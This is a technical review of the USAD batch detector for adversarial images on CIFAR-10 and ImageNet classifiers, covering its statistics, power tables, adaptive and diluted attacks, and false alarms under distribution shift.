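The noise statistic compares how strongly the features of clean and suspicious inputs react to small random changes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make 200 copies of each input, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each copy.
2. Run the copies through the network and record their features, reduced to fewer dimensions.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of those features, which records how much they vary in each direction and which of them vary together.
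4. Compare the matrices of the clean and suspicious batches using the MMD formula, with a kernel that measures how alike two matrices are.

The idea resembles dropout uncertainty, but the randomness is in the image, not the network. With 200 copies of each image, a batch of 50 requires 10,000 runs of the network. In timed trials on CIFAR-10, the complete test took 0.13 seconds per batch, and the spread statistic alone took 0.016 seconds. Halving the number of copies to 100 hardly changed the noise statistic's power.

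USAD joins the two statistics in a vector $T$ and computes

$$T^\top \Sigma^{-1} T,$$

where $\Sigma$ records how the statistics vary, separately and together, between batches of clean data. Suppose that the spread statistic is 3 standard deviations in size and the noise statistic is 2. If they are uncorrelated on clean data, the combined value is $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$. If they have a correlation of 0.8, it is 9.4, because much of the second result repeats the first.

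A permutation test then sets the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate cannot exceed the chosen level if clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference data. They drop the wild bootstrap, so their guarantee again requires independent inputs.

### Results with small batches

Zhou and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, changing pixel values by up to 4/255. The power of each test at a level of 5% was:

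| Test | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 30 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| MMD-DUAL (an MMD test that combines kernels) | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise statistic | 49% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| Spread statistic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The spread statistic reached 100% without the noise statistic, so the noise statistic was not needed here. Part of SAMMD's disadvantage came from its single kernel, since MMD-DUAL did much better with 10 inputs.

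USAD also did better when the attacker had used a different network. SAMMD, using ResNet-18's features, detected 99.5% of batches made with AutoAttack against ResNet-18, but only 39% of those made against a wider network. USAD detected every batch in both cases. Gao and colleagues had tested such transfers only between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have similar designs.

Smaller changes were harder to detect. At 1/255, with 50 inputs per batch, USAD's power on CIFAR-10 ranged from 22% for the basic iterative method to 81% for FGSM. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it ranged from 14% to 75%, but on a vision transformer it was 100% for all five attacks. Adding MMD as a third statistic did not help with these small changes. In a separate run at 1/255, it lowered the power against PGD from 77% to 61%.

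The iterative attacks took only five steps, each a fifth of the maximum change, which left little opportunity to find less conspicuous solutions.

### Attackers who know about USAD

Zhou and colleagues also gave PGD a second goal: to lower the detector's statistic while raising the classifier's loss. They ran a separate attack on each statistic and on the combination, again with changes of up to 4/255:

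| Target of the attack | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 30 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread statistic | 19% | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| Noise statistic | 39% | 71% | 77% | 91% |
| USAD | 82% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

With 10 inputs, the attack reduced the spread statistic's power from 100% to 19%. USAD's power was still 82%, and it returned to 100% with 30 inputs. Zhou and colleagues see this recovery as an advantage of testing batches, because an attacker who leaves a small difference in every input becomes easier to detect as inputs accumulate.

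The attack may have been too weak to support this conclusion. Its loss, as printed, sums the classifier's loss over all the images and subtracts the detector's statistic once, with no constant to balance the two. The spread statistic cannot exceed 1, but the summed classifier loss grows with the number of images. Carlini and Wagner's own attack searches for a suitable constant.

A longer attack was more successful. Zhou and colleagues adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack to USAD and ran it for 200 steps per image. USAD then detected only 44.8% of batches of 50 adversarial inputs, and the noise statistic alone detected 41.5%. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that PFD, a recent detector of individual inputs, caught none of the inputs from the same kind of attack. But the result shows that a batch of 50 does not always restore USAD's power.

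The adversarial changes in this experiment had an average distortion of 0.072, whereas a limit of 4/255 allows distortions of up to 0.87. USAD also misses many ordinary attacks at 1/255, so the smaller changes, rather than the attacker's knowledge, may explain some of the drop. The attacker still obtained wrong labels with tiny changes and passed the test more than half the time. The attack used fixed constants, and tuning them for each image might lower the detection rate further.

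The researchers who developed USAD ran all of these attacks themselves. The evidence for the newer methods also comes from overlapping groups, because Feng Liu co-wrote the papers on SAMMD, EPS-AD, DDAD and USAD. Zhou and colleagues cite the attack by Kaya and colleagues as an inspiration, but their PGD experiment follows the strategy that Gao and colleagues used on SAMMD.

### Dilution by a patient attacker

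An attacker can mix adversarial inputs with clean ones in a batch. With changes of 4/255 and batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches that were 40% adversarial but only 35% of those that were 20% adversarial. The spread statistic alone detected 78% of the batches that were 20% adversarial. The noise statistic detected only 7%, close to its false alarm rate, so including it mostly added random variation. An operator who expects batches with few adversarial inputs would therefore prefer the spread statistic, but it also lost the most power when an attacker targeted it.

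Zhou and colleagues tested lower shares with larger changes, of up to 8/255, and a fixed reference set of 100 clean images. USAD flagged the following shares of batches:

| Adversarial share | 50 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

When 2% of a batch is adversarial, a batch of 50 contains one adversarial input, and USAD flagged 5% of such batches, the same as the test's significance level. If an attacker sent 100 adversarial inputs among 4,900 clean ones, one in each batch of 50, the operator would see about five alarms in 100 batches, about as many as expected without an attack. The attacker would not have to supply the clean inputs if other users were already sending them.

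Larger batches helped less than one might expect because the reference set stayed the same size. The power depends on the effective sample size

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m},$$

where $n$ is the number of reference images and $m$ is the batch size. With 100 reference images, it is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size, which agrees with the rule for MMD.

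By that rule, at an adversarial share of 2%, matching the top row's 65% power would take 25 times the effective sample size, or about 830. The operator would need roughly 1,700 reference images and 1,700 inputs per batch. A full batch would contain about 33 adversarial inputs, and the operator would have to hold back every input until the batch was full to stop them from reaching the classifier.

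### False alarms from harmless changes

USAD's guarantee applies only to batches from exactly the same distribution as the reference data, but real traffic also changes for reasons other than attacks, such as a new camera model or a different season. In the earlier measurements by Grosse and colleagues, blurring the images raised the MMD more than any attack did.

Zhou and colleagues tested both statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the noise statistic flagged 7.8% of these clean batches and the spread statistic flagged 9.8%. Both statistics were far higher for batches of PGD images with changes of up to 4/255. When they raised the thresholds so that each statistic flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, each still detected more than 99% of the PGD batches.

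The experiment suggests that an operator can allow for a known, mild change with little loss of detection power, at least against attackers who fill the batch with adversarial inputs and know nothing about the detector. It is much less reassuring about diluted attacks, because a threshold high enough to allow a harmless change also misses any attack that moves the statistic by the same amount. An attacker can reduce that movement by sending fewer adversarial inputs per batch.

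Larger batches make this conflict worse because they increase the power to detect harmless changes as well as diluted attacks. With enough inputs, a test for exact equality will reject almost every batch whose source has changed at all. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether two distributions are close enough rather than equal, and leave a formal version for future work. An operator would still have to decide how much change is acceptable, using examples of harmless changes that may not resemble future ones.

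### Finding the adversarial inputs in a flagged batch

Zhou and colleagues describe USAD as a monitor that can prompt an operator to slow traffic from a source, start a more resource-intensive defence or request human review. USAD does not classify individual inputs as adversarial, which they defend by citing Florian Tramèr's 2022 result that detecting single adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

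They also suggest ranking the inputs in a flagged batch by how much each contributes to the statistic, so that the largest contributors can be examined first. This is possible because both statistics are sums that split into one contribution per input. They have not proved any guarantee for this ranking.

For the spread statistic, the ranking amounts to a familiar score. An input's share of the batch's spread is

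$$v_j = \frac{1}{m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\ell\big(\phi(y_i),\phi(y_j)\big)\right).$$

The average inside the brackets is a kernel density estimate at the input's feature vector. It is close to Feinman and colleagues' density score, but it uses the other inputs in the batch instead of the training data. If the batch is more scattered than clean data, the ranking puts the inputs with the lowest density first. An attacker can therefore move an adversarial input down the ranking by placing its features in a crowded region, even if the test flags the whole batch.
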